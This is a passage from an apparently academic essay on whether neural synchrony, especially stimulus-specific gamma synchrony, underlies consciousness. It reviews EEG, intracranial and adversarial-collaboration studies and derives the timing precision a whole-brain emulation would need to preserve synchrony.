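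Network models give a similar reason to doubt that brain-wide synchrony is useful. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* describes simulations in which Tononi and Sporns began with random networks, made small changes to the wiring, and kept the versions with the highest neural complexity. The networks became modular, with dense connections within groups of units and fewer between groups, much like the cortex. The paper argues that such a network combines information from its modules inefficiently if it has to rely on global synchrony.

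On this account, synchrony is useful in some places and harmful in others, so I think the charge that integration and differentiation have replaced it as the explanation is largely correct. Synchrony might still be a useful sign that parts of the brain are working together. But if another mechanism integrated them equally well and left as many states available, a defender of integration and differentiation would have no reason to expect the person to be any less conscious.

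To keep synchrony central, a theorist would have to say that the states that matter are patterns of synchrony. Consciousness would then require that many different groupings of neurons can synchronize, one after another, and a system with no pairwise synchrony would not qualify however complex it was. Mateos and colleagues measured something close to this variety. The theory explains seizures fairly well, since the patterns of synchrony become less varied, but the supporting evidence from deep sleep is mostly confined to low frequencies. A theorist who ties consciousness to gamma synchrony would need to show that gamma patterns also become less varied when sleepers have no experience.

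Counting a brain's patterns of synchrony would not show whether they have anything to do with what the person experiences. Binding theorists proposed synchrony to explain how the brain combines features such as color and shape into one perceived object. But someone could look steadily at a red square while her brain ran through thousands of patterns of synchrony, none of which linked the cells for red to the cells for square.

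## Synchrony that depends on what is perceived

Binding theorists can answer the case of the red square by requiring more than variety. On their theory, the cells for red must synchronize with the cells for square when someone sees a red square, and with other cells when she sees something else. Synchrony is stimulus-specific if the cells that synchronize change in this way with what is perceived. Binding theorists can then claim that only stimulus-specific synchrony supports consciousness. Seizures and deep sleep would not count against this claim, because their synchrony does not depend on what is in front of the patient or sleeper.

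### Two overlapping objects

When a sheet of red dots drifts left over a sheet of green dots drifting right, the two sheets fill the same area, so position doesn't show which colour goes with which direction. Cells that respond to red, green, leftward motion and rightward motion all fire, and they would fire at the same rates if the red dots drifted right and the green dots left.

The timing of the cells' firing can distinguish the two scenes. Suppose the cells for red and leftward fire together at the start of each 25-millisecond gamma cycle, and the cells for green and rightward fire together 12.5 milliseconds later. If the dots swap directions, the red cells start firing with the rightward cells. In a brain where all four groups always fire together, the timing is the same for both scenes, so it gives receiving cells no information about which colour is moving left.

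The phase-locking value is a poor guide to this difference, because it is just as high for a constant delay as for no delay:

| How the four groups fire | Red and leftward | Red and green | Average over all six pairs | Timing shows the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Two pairs, half a cycle apart | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Two pairs, with unrelated timing | 1 | About 0 | About 0.33 | Yes |

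A brain that sees the two sheets as separate can therefore have the same average synchrony as one that sees them as merged, or a third as much. To test the refined claim, an experimenter has to find out which cells are synchronized with each other, and whether those pairings change when the percept changes.

The grouping also has to last for more than one gamma cycle. Two unrelated cells will fire in the same quarter of a cycle about one time in four. If their timing varies independently from cycle to cycle, they will do so in three consecutive cycles only about one time in 64, so a match over three cycles, or 75 milliseconds, is much better evidence of a grouping than a match in one. But a grouping that stays fixed throughout a ten-second seizure cannot follow a percept that changes several times in that period.

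### Older than the seizure objection

Binding theorists required synchrony to be selective from the start, so the requirement is not an ad hoc reply to the seizure argument. In 1981, von der Malsburg proposed that neurons carry two signals. A cell's firing rate shows how strongly its feature is present, and the timing of its spikes relative to other cells' spikes shows which features belong together. If all cells fired in synchrony, their timing could not separate one group of features from another.

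Charles Gray, Peter König, Engel and Singer tested the idea in 1989 by showing cats moving bars of light and recording from separate places in the visual cortex. The cells synchronized when two bars moved in the same direction, and most strongly when a single long bar crossed both receptive fields. They did not synchronize when the bars moved in opposite directions. In a 1995 review, Singer and Gray predicted that a cell should synchronize with different cells when the stimulus changes. Engel and Singer's 2001 account also relied on selective grouping. All of this work came before the seizure argument, which Tononi and Koch published in 2008.

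Selectivity is an old requirement, but using it to explain why someone is conscious at all is newer. In 1994 Singer suggested that activity has to be coherent enough to cross the threshold of awareness, which is a condition on the amount of synchrony. A defender who now says that seizures abolish consciousness because they abolish selective grouping is using selectivity in the newer way.

It isn't obvious that the requirement can explain why people lose consciousness during seizures. People who glimpse several coloured letters while attending to something else sometimes report a colour on the wrong letter. Their binding has failed, but they are fully conscious. If a seizure only prevented the brain from marking which features belong together, one might expect the patient to have a jumbled experience rather than none. Engel and colleagues could reply that a few mistaken pairings are very different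 from no pairing at all, but this helps only if they are right that a structureless experience is impossible.

### Faces in black and white patches

Eugenio Rodriguez, Francisco Varela and colleagues published the best-known human experiment in 1999. They showed people Mooney faces, which are pictures made of black and white patches, for 200 milliseconds each. Most people see a face when the picture is upright and a meaningless pattern when it is upside down. Ten people took part, according to the blog post *Synchrony and "Perception's Shadow"* (2006).

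Trujillo, Peterson and colleagues (2004) describe the analysis in *EEG phase synchrony differences across visual perception conditions may depend on recording*. Rodriguez's group compared trials in which people saw an upright picture as a face with trials in which they saw no face in an upside-down picture. These made up about 70 per cent of the trials for each orientation. Gamma power on the scalp rose in both conditions, peaking at about 230 milliseconds, and rose more for faces. Phase synchrony between electrodes initially increased only when people saw a face, and was highest 200 to 260 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It then fell below its starting level, and rose again in both conditions around the time people pressed a button. Rodriguez's group interpreted the first rise as the brain binding the patches into a face, and the fall as the brain breaking up that grouping before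 forming another for the movement.

The result supports a theory of consciousness less than it seems to, because people who saw no face still saw black and white patches. If phase synchrony really didn't increase in their brains, they had a visual experience without that increase, which would be evidence against the claim that such synchrony is necessary. Trujillo and colleagues were also puzzled, because they expected synchrony to bind the features of the meaningless pattern too.

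They repeated the experiment with 12 students and added a third kind of picture, with the patches scrambled. The students saw faces in 72 per cent of the upright pictures, 31 per cent of the upside-down ones and 5 per cent of the scrambled ones. With the original method of analysis, phase synchrony was again higher for faces.

But this difference depended on the choice of frequency. The original method compared all the conditions at the frequency where each person's gamma power was greatest for upright faces. If the meaningless patterns produced synchrony at a slightly different frequency, the comparison would miss it. When Trujillo and colleagues instead chose the frequency with the most synchrony in each condition, the conditions no longer differed. Rodriguez told them that in his group's data, power had peaked at about the same frequency for upright and upside-down pictures, so the bias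 may have been smaller in the original study.

Small eye movements caused a second problem. Both studies measured every scalp electrode's voltage against an electrode on the nose, which also picks up activity from the eyes. A flick of the eyes therefore appeared on all channels at once. Between 200 and 250 milliseconds, when synchrony was highest, Trujillo and colleagues found these artefacts in 23 per cent of trials with perceived faces, 20 per cent with upside-down pictures and 18 per cent with scrambled ones. When they removed the shared signal mathematically, synchrony became much weaker, but a difference between upright and upside-down pictures remained until they also changed the choice of frequency.

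Their own choice is also biased, because taking the best of 41 frequencies in every condition will produce a peak in each condition, even if some of the peaks are due to chance. A study of 12 people could also easily miss a real difference. The two studies do not settle whether seeing a face produces more gamma synchrony across the scalp than seeing a meaningless pattern does.

Electrodes inside the brain are much less affected by the eyes. Klopp, Marinkovic and colleagues (2000), in *Early widespread cortical distribution of coherent fusiform face selective activity*, recorded from 16 epilepsy patients during memory tasks with faces and words. Between 160 and 230 milliseconds after a face appeared, the fusiform gyrus, an area on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces, became more coherent with temporal, parietal and frontal areas. Words had little or no effect. The coherence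 between the fusiform gyrus and other areas therefore depended on what the patients saw, as the refined claim requires. But the delay between activity in the fusiform gyrus and in the other areas grew steadily with distance, so the coherence could also have come from a single wave of activity spreading outwards after each face.

### Seen and unseen words

Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007), in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, compared conscious with unconscious processing. Fifteen people saw a pattern of squares and diamonds for 67 milliseconds, a word for 33 milliseconds, and then another pattern. About half a second later, they had to say whether a second word was the same as the first. The researchers made the first word visible or invisible by changing the brightness of the patterns. People answered correctly 94.5 per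 cent of the time when the first word was visible and 52.2 per cent when it was invisible, no better than guessing.

The invisible words still reached the brain's language systems. In a separate test with 20 people, an invisible word made them about 15 milliseconds faster at classifying a visible word of the same category.

Gamma power rose by similar amounts for visible and invisible words, but phase synchrony was higher for visible words between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared. This synchrony was measured at 50 to 57 cycles a second and averaged over all 2,016 pairs of electrodes. Many of the synchronous pairs linked the back of the head to the front, or one hemisphere to the other. Other differences between seen and unseen words came later, including a large voltage change over the front of the head that began at 130 milliseconds. Melloni and colleagues proposed that the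 early burst of long-distance synchrony gives a word access to consciousness and sets off the later events. In a review, Dehaene and Changeux (2011) also list long-distance synchrony, in the beta and gamma bands, among the objective signs of conscious access.

The burst lasted fewer than three gamma cycles, but its start and length are approximate because each estimate of phase used 128 milliseconds of signal. Melloni and colleagues note that such a short burst doesn't fit well with theories that predict a sustained response to whatever is consciously perceived.

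The statistical evidence is modest. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.044, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers also chose the time and frequency window for this test after searching many time points and frequencies for differences, so the test is not an independent confirmation.

The synchrony could also arise without any communication between regions. The phase-locking value measures whether the phase difference between two electrodes is the same on every trial. If a visible word sets off a response of 50 cycles a second at a fixed moment in each of two regions, their phase difference will be constant even if neither region affects the other. Gamma power might not change either, because the word could shift the timing of existing oscillations. Melloni and colleagues found no early difference in the average response to visible and invisible words,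 but they had filtered out everything above 20 cycles a second from that average. The delays between electrodes varied considerably, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

If the result is right, long-distance synchrony distinguishes words people see from words they don't. The result doesn't show that the synchrony was stimulus-specific, because an average over all pairs of electrodes would look the same if every visible word synchronized the same pairs. The researchers did not compare the patterns for different words.

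An older animal experiment by Fries and colleagues comes closer. They showed a different moving pattern to each eye of squinting cats and used the cats' eye movements to infer which pattern they perceived. Cells driven by the eye that saw the perceived pattern became more synchronous, and cells driven by the other eye became less so, with little change in firing rates. Synchrony followed what the cats apparently perceived, but the experiment did not test how the features of a single pattern are grouped.

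### Selective synchrony under anaesthesia

The experiment with bars of light that first supported the refined claim also provides some of the best evidence against it, because the cats were anaesthetised. If they experienced nothing, then stimulus-specific synchrony, like gamma synchrony in general, is not sufficient for consciousness.

Nobody knows whether they did. A defender could also say that the cells were all in one visual area, and that consciousness needs selective synchrony between areas. But in 1991 Engel and his colleagues also reported synchrony between the two hemispheres, and between two different visual areas, in anaesthetised cats. The defender would then have to require synchrony that extends further, perhaps to the frontal and parietal cortex. That claim is hard to distinguish from the global workspace theory, and it relies on the reach of the synchrony at least as much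 as on its selectivity to explain consciousness.

Engel and colleagues had accepted that binding can apparently happen without consciousness, so a loss of selective synchrony might at most explain some losses of consciousness. That explanation requires only that selective synchrony be necessary for consciousness.

### Responses to sights and sounds in sleep and seizures

In 2022, Hanna Hayat, Yuval Nir and colleagues reported recordings from inside the brains of epilepsy patients who heard sounds while awake and asleep. During sleep, sounds still made neurons in and around the auditory cortex fire strongly, and still increased gamma activity there. The main difference was in activity at about 10 to 30 cycles a second, which drops after a sound during waking but dropped much less during sleep. The researchers interpreted this smaller drop as a loss of feedback from higher areas.

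The cortex also keeps responding to stimuli during absence seizures. Mathilde Chipaux and colleagues reported in 2013 that the visual cortex of young patients still responded to visual stimuli during spike-wave discharges. In rats with absence seizures, cells in the touch area of the cortex still fired when the experimenters moved the rats' whiskers.

These findings rule out a simple version of the view that local responses are enough for consciousness. They fit evidence that gamma responses in the higher visual cortex of waking people can follow the clarity of a picture, even when having seen the picture before has changed what they report seeing.

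These findings are much weaker evidence against the refined claim, because they concern how strongly one area responds. Researchers could show selective coordination only by finding cells in different areas that fire in step with each other for one sound and with different cells for another. The limited evidence suggests that coordination between areas fails. In the rats described earlier, a tone could still reach the primary auditory cortex during a seizure but no longer produced its usual response in a higher area, and in non-REM sleep the response to a magnetic pulse dies out near the coil. The gamma bursts in up states and the gamma synchrony after convulsions do not test the claim, because those recordings did not relate synchrony to any stimulus.

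A future study could easily mistake local responses for coordination between areas. If a click reaches two areas at fixed delays, their phase difference will stay constant from trial to trial, during both sleep and waking. Researchers would have to subtract the average response to the click and see whether any synchrony remains.

### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of content-specific synchrony, which the Cogitate collaboration designed to test those two theories rather than binding theories. Tononi, Koch, Dehaene and other supporters of the two theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Lucia Melloni, who had led the experiment with masked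 words, was one of the collaboration's senior members.

According to the study plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, integrated information theory implies that each distinct experience has its own pattern of synchrony between early visual areas and areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces. Ferrante and colleagues add that this synchrony should be in the gamma band and last as long as the experience. The workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between the category areas and the prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared.

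The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. All the pictures were easy to see. The study used functional MRI, magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head) and, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

The main measure of synchrony was pairwise phase consistency. It takes the phase difference between two signals on each of N trials, and averages the cosine of the angle between every pair of these differences. It is related to the phase-locking value by

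PPC = (N × PLV² − 1) / (N − 1)

Unlike the phase-locking value, it averages 0 for unrelated signals however few trials there are. With many trials, it is close to the square of the phase-locking value.

Ferrante and colleagues found synchrony at 2 to 25 cycles a second between early visual areas and category areas, and it depended on whether the picture was a face or an object. But it ended within three quarters of a second, and the fixed response to the picture appearing explained most of it. They found no sustained synchrony in the gamma band. The recordings from inside the skull also showed no content-specific phase synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period.

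An exploratory analysis gave a different result. After removing the average response, the researchers measured whether the strength of activity in two areas rose and fell together. Gamma activity in the prefrontal cortex was linked in this way to both face and object areas at about the time the workspace theory predicted. Early visual areas were briefly linked to object areas but showed little link to face areas. But correlated strength of activity is not the synchrony that binding theories require.

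The evidence that gamma synchrony was absent in early visual areas is not very strong. Only 12 of the electrodes were in those areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the analysis included only four patients. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit no effect and an effect, ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 in favour of no effect. A value of 1.15 is almost no evidence, and researchers usually look for at least 3. The magnetic recordings gave values above 3, but they were made from outside the head and could easily have missed synchrony among small groups of cells.

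Ferrante and colleagues describe the lack of sustained synchrony as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, though they accept that too few electrodes may explain it. They also say that synchrony theory does not predict sustained synchrony. That is fair to theorists who think a short burst is enough to make something conscious, as Melloni and colleagues had proposed. But the view that gamma synchrony holds the features of a face together for as long as a person sees it does seem to predict sustained synchrony, because the pictures stayed in view for up to a second and a half.

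Modolo and colleagues suggest that a low-frequency rhythm first brings distant regions into one network, and that gamma activity then binds and transfers information within it. A defender might argue that brief synchrony below 25 cycles a second could be the first step. But if most of this synchrony is only two areas responding to the same picture, it is weak evidence that they formed a network, and the gamma step is still missing.

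The electrodes were also too coarse to pick out the cells that carry a picture's features. Ferrante and colleagues note that animal studies could help by recording single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

### What would refute the refined claim

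The experiments with words and with pictures each test half of the claim. Melloni and colleagues compared seen with unseen words but did not check whether patterns of synchrony differed from word to word. The Cogitate collaboration checked whether the patterns differed between faces and objects, but its participants saw all the pictures. A decisive experiment would make both comparisons, and the drifting red and green dots would suit it.

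Researchers would first find cells that synchronize with different partners when the dots swap directions, either in people with fine electrodes or in monkeys trained to report what they see. They would then hide the dots with masks, as Melloni and colleagues hid words. If the cells still changed partners as reliably and for as many cycles while the subject could not tell that any dots were there, stimulus-specific synchrony would not be sufficient for seeing them. A more demanding version would use two overlapping melodies during deep sleep. Researchers would swap the instruments that play them, look for cells that change partners, and immediately wake the sleeper to ask what she had been experiencing.

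To refute the claim that such synchrony is necessary, researchers would have to show that someone plainly sees red dots moving left while the cells for red and leftward motion keep no consistent timing. This is harder to show, because electrodes reach only a few of the relevant cells, and others might have been synchronized. The best evidence would come from cells that changed which other cells they synchronized with on some trials but not on others, although the subject saw the dots equally well on both.

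Selective synchrony in an unconscious brain, or its absence in a conscious one, would count against the defender's view only if she had said beforehand which cells have to synchronize, at what frequency and for how long. Otherwise she could respond to the first result by requiring more regions or more cycles, and to the second by asking for finer electrodes.

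## What each requirement would demand of a brain emulation's timing

Specifying which cells must synchronize, at what frequency and for how long also determines how precisely a brain emulation must copy those cells' timing. The timing requirements differ greatly between the original claim that synchrony is enough for consciousness, the claim that coordination must also be differentiated, and the claim that synchrony must depend on what the person perceives.

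Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just as she does, but it is only a simulation because it does not capture the causal structure of the brain that produced the diary. Questions about neural timing arise only for emulations, since a simulation need not contain any neurons.

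### How timing errors weaken synchrony

Suppose an emulation copies two neurons but adds a random error ε to the interval between their spikes. This is the relative timing error. A delay that affects both neurons equally leaves the interval unchanged, so it does not count. One cycle at frequency f lasts 1/f seconds and corresponds to 2π radians, so an error of ε seconds shifts the phase difference Δφ by 2πfε. The phase-locking value in the emulation is therefore

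PLV(emulation) = | average of exp(i(Δφ + 2πfε)) |

If the error does not depend on the true phase difference, this splits into two factors:

PLV(emulation) = PLV(brain) × | average of exp(i2πfε) |

If the errors also follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the second factor has a simple form:

PLV(emulation) = PLV(brain) × exp(−½(2πfσ)²)

The same error therefore does far more damage at high frequencies. These are the proportions of the brain's phase-locking value that remain:

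| Relative timing error (σ) | 1 Hz | 3 Hz | 40 Hz | 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 3 ms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 5 ms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 10 ms | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 25 ms | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An emulation with an error of 10 milliseconds would keep nearly all the synchrony of an absence seizure and lose nearly all the synchrony in the gamma band. To keep a proportion r of the brain's value, the error can be at most

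σ = √(−2 ln r) / (2πf)

An emulation can keep 90 per cent of the synchrony with a timing error of about 7 per cent of a cycle. That is 1.8 milliseconds at 40 cycles a second, 24 milliseconds at three, and 73 milliseconds at one.

Here σ describes the emulation's resulting timing, which may differ from the errors in its parts. Because neurons influence one another, a network that tends to synchronize may correct a small error in one cell, while another network may amplify it. An engineer could not work out from this formula alone how accurately to model each synapse.

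The right σ may also depend on the frequency. *Synaptic input variation enhances rate coding at the expense of temporal precision* reports on neurons in the cochlear nucleus, an early relay for hearing. Its measurements give a vector strength of 0.86 for sounds at 350 cycles a second, 0.61 at 1,000 and 0.06 at 3,500. Locking weakens as frequency rises, as the formula predicts, but more slowly than it would if the timing error were fixed. If the spike times followed a bell curve, their standard deviations would be about 0.25, 0.16 and 0.11 milliseconds, so an error measured at one frequency is a poor guide to the error at another.

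A coarse clock can instead make an emulation more synchronous than the brain. If the emulation advances in steps of 5 milliseconds, two spikes that should be 2 milliseconds apart land in the same step 60 per cent of the time and become exactly simultaneous. The formula does not apply here, because the error depends on the true interval between the spikes. Most current simulations avoid this problem because they typically update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Their timing errors are more likely to come from wrong estimates of how fast signals travel along fibres or how quickly cells respond.

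### Different spikes, same synchrony

An emulation can meet these tolerances without copying the time of every spike. Suppose two cells in the brain fire together on a random half of gamma cycles and stay silent on the rest, and their emulated counterparts do the same on an independently chosen random half. About half of the brain's spikes then have no counterpart in the emulation, but the firing rates and the phase-locking value are the same.

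Conversely, an emulation can copy every spike fairly well and still lose gamma synchrony. If each cell's spikes have independent timing errors of 7 milliseconds, the relative error between two cells is about 10 milliseconds (7 × √2). Nearly nine in ten spikes would still fall in the same 50-millisecond bin as in the brain, but only 4 per cent of the synchrony at 40 cycles a second would remain.

Copying every spike is probably impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences grow until two copies behave differently. But the brain works despite considerable noise, so they suggest a weaker standard, in which an emulation's errors only have to be smaller than that noise. Researchers could apply this standard to synchrony by measuring how much the phase-locking value between two sites varies when a person repeats the same task. If the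 emulation's value is within that range, its synchrony resembles the brain's about as closely as the brain's synchrony in one trial resembles that in another.

### Bare synchrony

If synchrony alone were enough for consciousness, an emulation would only have to reach the required amount of synchrony at the required frequency. The timing error it could tolerate would depend on the threshold. Suppose consciousness requires a gamma phase-locking value of 0.3. If the value in waking people is 0.6, the emulation can lose half of its synchrony, which allows an error of 4.7 milliseconds. If the waking value is only 0.35, the error can be no more than 2.2 milliseconds. Unless a theorist specifies the threshold, engineers can't calculate how accurate the timing must be.

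This requirement is also easy to meet without copying a brain. A programmer could add a clock signal that made all the simulated cells fire in perfect synchrony 40 times a second, whatever their wiring. If slow synchrony were enough, an emulation in a permanent seizure would count as conscious too.

A simulated EEG could also mislead someone judging an emulation. Large slow waves persist despite timing errors of tens of milliseconds, so a badly timed emulation might produce a convincing recording of deep sleep or a seizure. Its waking EEG would be a better test, because errors of that size would remove the faster coordination.

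### Differentiated coordination

For differentiated coordination, an emulation has to reproduce the combinations of activity that the brain can enter and the way its parts constrain one another. Matching individual cells and pairs of cells may not be enough. For example, a copy of the eight-unit system with four free units and four parity units could match the original in having each unit on half of the time and no two units correlated, yet still fail to reproduce the parity constraints.

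A copy made of eight independent units meets both conditions exactly and even matches the original in every group of three units. But it has lost all the integration, with a neural complexity of 0 instead of 9.6 bits. It can enter 256 states instead of 16, so someone who measured differentiation by counting states would rate it above the original.

The fault appears only in groups of four or more units. Free units A, B and C and the parity unit that depends on them can enter only 8 combinations of states in the original, but all 16 in the copy. Better timing would not help, because the copy lacks the connections that make one unit depend on the others. Real cortex probably differs from the parity system, so a copy that matched its pairs of cells would do better than this one, though it could still miss whatever depends on larger groups.

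Timing may matter less for differentiation than for gamma synchrony if each relevant state lasts tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Suppose eight units change state together every 100 milliseconds, and an emulation adds a relative timing error of 10 milliseconds between any two of them. The first and last units then change about 20 milliseconds apart on average, and in that interval the system is in a mixture of its old and new states. It is in the correct state for the other 80 milliseconds, so the emulation preserves most of the sequence of states, although the same error would destroy almost all synchrony at 40 cycles a second.

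If each state lasted 300 milliseconds, mixtures of old and new states would take up only about 7 per cent of the time, but if each lasted 25 milliseconds, they would take up about 80 per cent. Larger systems take longer to change over, and a thousand units with the same relative error would need about 46 milliseconds, although a theorist might not care about a few late units. The mixtures can also include combinations that the brain never enters, so poor timing, like missing connections, can increase the number of states while weakening integration.

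It is unclear how long the relevant states last. If they were patterns of spikes lasting a few milliseconds, differentiation would require at least as much precision as gamma synchrony. Crick and Koch's guess that becoming conscious of something takes 50 to 250 milliseconds suggests that longer states matter, but it is not an estimate of how long a state lasts.

Even if the states last a long time, the cells that produce them may need precise timing. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some synapses become stronger or weaker depending on which of two cells fires first, with a precision of less than 5 milliseconds. If two spikes should be 5 milliseconds apart, a typical error of 5 milliseconds in their relative timing would reverse their order about 16 per cent of the time. An emulation with such errors might start with the right repertoire of states and gradually lose it by strengthening the wrong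 connections.

### Stimulus-specific synchrony

To reproduce stimulus-specific synchrony, an emulation has to preserve which cells fire together and how precisely they do so. In the drifting-dots example, the red and leftward cells fire 12.5 milliseconds before the green and rightward cells. If the emulation shifts a red cell by more than 6.25 milliseconds relative to its partner, the red cell fires closer in time to the wrong group.

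This happens on about 4 per cent of cycles with a relative error of 3 milliseconds, 21 per cent with 5 milliseconds, and 47 per cent with 10 milliseconds, which is close to chance.

A grouping that lasts for several cycles is more robust to timing errors. If the errors are independent from one cycle to the next, and a receiving cell could use the majority result from three cycles, a 5-millisecond error would produce the wrong grouping 11 per cent of the time, and a 10-millisecond error would do so 46 per cent of the time. At 40 cycles a second, an emulation would therefore need a relative error of about 3 milliseconds or less, or up to 5 if occasional mistakes are acceptable.

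Constant timing errors matter here as well. Suppose the emulation makes every red cell fire exactly 12.5 milliseconds late. The phase-locking value between the red and leftward cells is still 1, so an engineer who checked only phase-locking values would miss the error. But the red cells now fire with the green and rightward cells, so a receiving cell gets the wrong information about which colour is moving left.

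Theories about groups of cells may allow more timing error than theories about pairs. Suppose a hundred red cells each fire once in every gamma cycle, with independent errors of 7 milliseconds. Any two of these cells keep only about 4 per cent of their phase-locking value with each other, but the group's combined activity keeps about 21 per cent of its gamma rhythm. Random timing would leave about 9 per cent. A researcher might therefore still detect when the group fires, but its spikes would be so spread out that a receiving cell might not respond to them as a single volley.

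A stimulus sometimes changes how tightly a group of cells is synchronized without changing which cells are in the group. *The Role of Thalamic Population Synchrony* describes thalamic cells whose spikes are more or less tightly grouped depending on the orientation of a moving grating. Suppose the spike times have a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds for one orientation and 6 for another. If an emulation added an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds to each cell's timing, these figures would rise to about 10.2 and 11.7, and the timing would hardly distinguish the two orientations. The emulation could therefore lose information that the brain's spike timing contains, whether or not that information has anything to do with consciousness.

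### Tests for waking, sleep and seizures

A good test of an emulation is whether waking, deep sleep and seizures all appear and differ from one another as they do in the brain. Matching a single state is weaker evidence, because the designers may have adjusted the emulation to produce it. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria, a "functional brain emulation" should produce a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep and waking. They also argue that if coherent oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct copy of those properties will produce the oscillations without anyone adding them.

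Researchers could test this by fitting the emulation only to waking recordings, then lowering its simulated acetylcholine and other neuromodulators to deep-sleep levels without adjusting anything else. Cortical cells should start alternating between up and down states, most slow waves should stay local, and raising the neuromodulators should restore waking activity. An emulation of a rat from a strain with absence seizures should also produce spike-wave discharges of about the right frequency, while one of a seizure-free rat should not.

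The simulated EEG and the activity of the cells behind it should both match the real brain's in each state. If every cortical cell fired on every cycle of a simulated absence seizure, the EEG might look right while the emulation was wrong, because many cells in awake rats skip cycles. The researchers would also need to compare gamma synchrony at the same pairs of sites in waking, sleep and seizures, and look at groups of four or more cells as well as pairs. They could check only a sample of these groups, since even 20 cells have over a million on/off combinations.

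Emulations would also allow some experiments that are impractical in people. An absence seizure, for example, is too short for the hundred or more magnetic pulses that researchers normally average. Researchers could save an emulation's state three seconds into a seizure, then deliver a simulated pulse from that same state a hundred times, with different random noise each time. The emulation's responses in waking and deep sleep should differ as they do in people. Its responses during seizures would be predictions that doctors could check with implanted electrodes.

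Researchers could test how much timing precision matters by deliberately reducing it. *Adaptation in somatosensory afferents improves rate and temporal coding* describes a simple version, in which experimenters added bell-curve errors of 6 per cent of a vibration cycle to the spike times in recorded responses to vibration, then measured how much information about the vibration remained. At 40 cycles a second, 6 per cent of a cycle is 1.5 milliseconds. A similar test could start with cells that change partners when the red and green dots swap directions, and increase the errors until the cells' timing no longer shows which way the red dots are moving.

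Changing the timing of recorded spikes can show what information the timing contains, but not whether the brain uses it. In a running emulation, researchers could add the same timing errors before the spikes reach other cells, adjust the connections to keep firing rates the same, and see whether the emulation still recognizes objects or follows instructions. This would come close to the experiment that Engel and colleagues doubted anyone could soon do in vertebrates. The result would show what the emulation can do with altered timing, but it wouldn't settle whether the emulation has experiences.

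Nobody yet has a complete record of a real brain to check an emulation's timing against. Carboncopies, an organization that runs the Brain Emulation Challenge, instead generates artificial brains whose exact wiring and behaviour are known, so that researchers can see where their reconstructions go wrong. Researchers could test reconstructions of timing in the same way, using an artificial brain with different waking, sleep and seizure activity, although success would not show that the methods work on living tissue.

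### What current emulations reproduce

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "probably conservative" to assume that an emulation would need a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. They said the evidence that exact spike timing is essential was incomplete. A relative timing error of 1.4 milliseconds would leave an emulation with 94 per cent of its phase-locking value at 40 cycles a second, but only 68 per cent at 100. The neuroscientist Randal Koene said in a 2014 MIRI interview, *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, that emulating the timing and patterns of spikes might often be adequate, though different parts of the brain might need different levels of detail.

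In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as a minimal brain emulation only if it includes nearly all of the brain's neurons, different cell types and an accurate map of the neurons' connections, and operates at the time scale of spiking. So far, the most successful models are of small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body and environment. Models of the adult fruit fly's brain have predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. For mice and humans, researchers are still trying to show that large simulations can run at all.

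These successes concern behaviour and the responses of particular circuits, so they do not show that a model would move correctly between waking, deep sleep and seizures. Many models lack parts they would probably need for this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still largely omit neuromodulation, and an emulation without it could not enter deep sleep the way the brain does.

Absence seizures pose a different problem for leaky integrate-and-fire models, the simplest spiking models. Each simulated cell adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Such cells do not produce the bursts that reticular cells fire during an absence seizure. A programmer could still make a network of them oscillate three times a second, but the mechanism would differ from the brain's.

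Recordings are also inadequate for checking fine timing. No method records single spikes from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once. Calcium imaging covers many cells but often takes only 1 to 30 images a second, and even the highest of those rates cannot capture a rhythm faster than 15 cycles a second. Electrodes are precise enough to measure gamma synchrony but record at most a few thousand cells.

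ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, measures how well models can use 10 seconds of activity from a larval zebrafish to predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. The recordings contain one measurement a second, too few to capture even the rhythm of an absence seizure. The score is the average size of the errors for individual neurons, so two models with the same score could differ in how groups of neurons behave together.

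The Allen Institute and its collaborators in Japan built the largest detailed simulation of a mammalian cortex. It models the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, scientists can use it to study brain waves and the spread of seizures. Because it leaves out the thalamus, it is better suited to studying up and down states than absence seizures. It also cannot be a copy of one particular mouse's wiring, because the largest dense map of a mouse brain in the 2025 report covers only a cubic millimetre.

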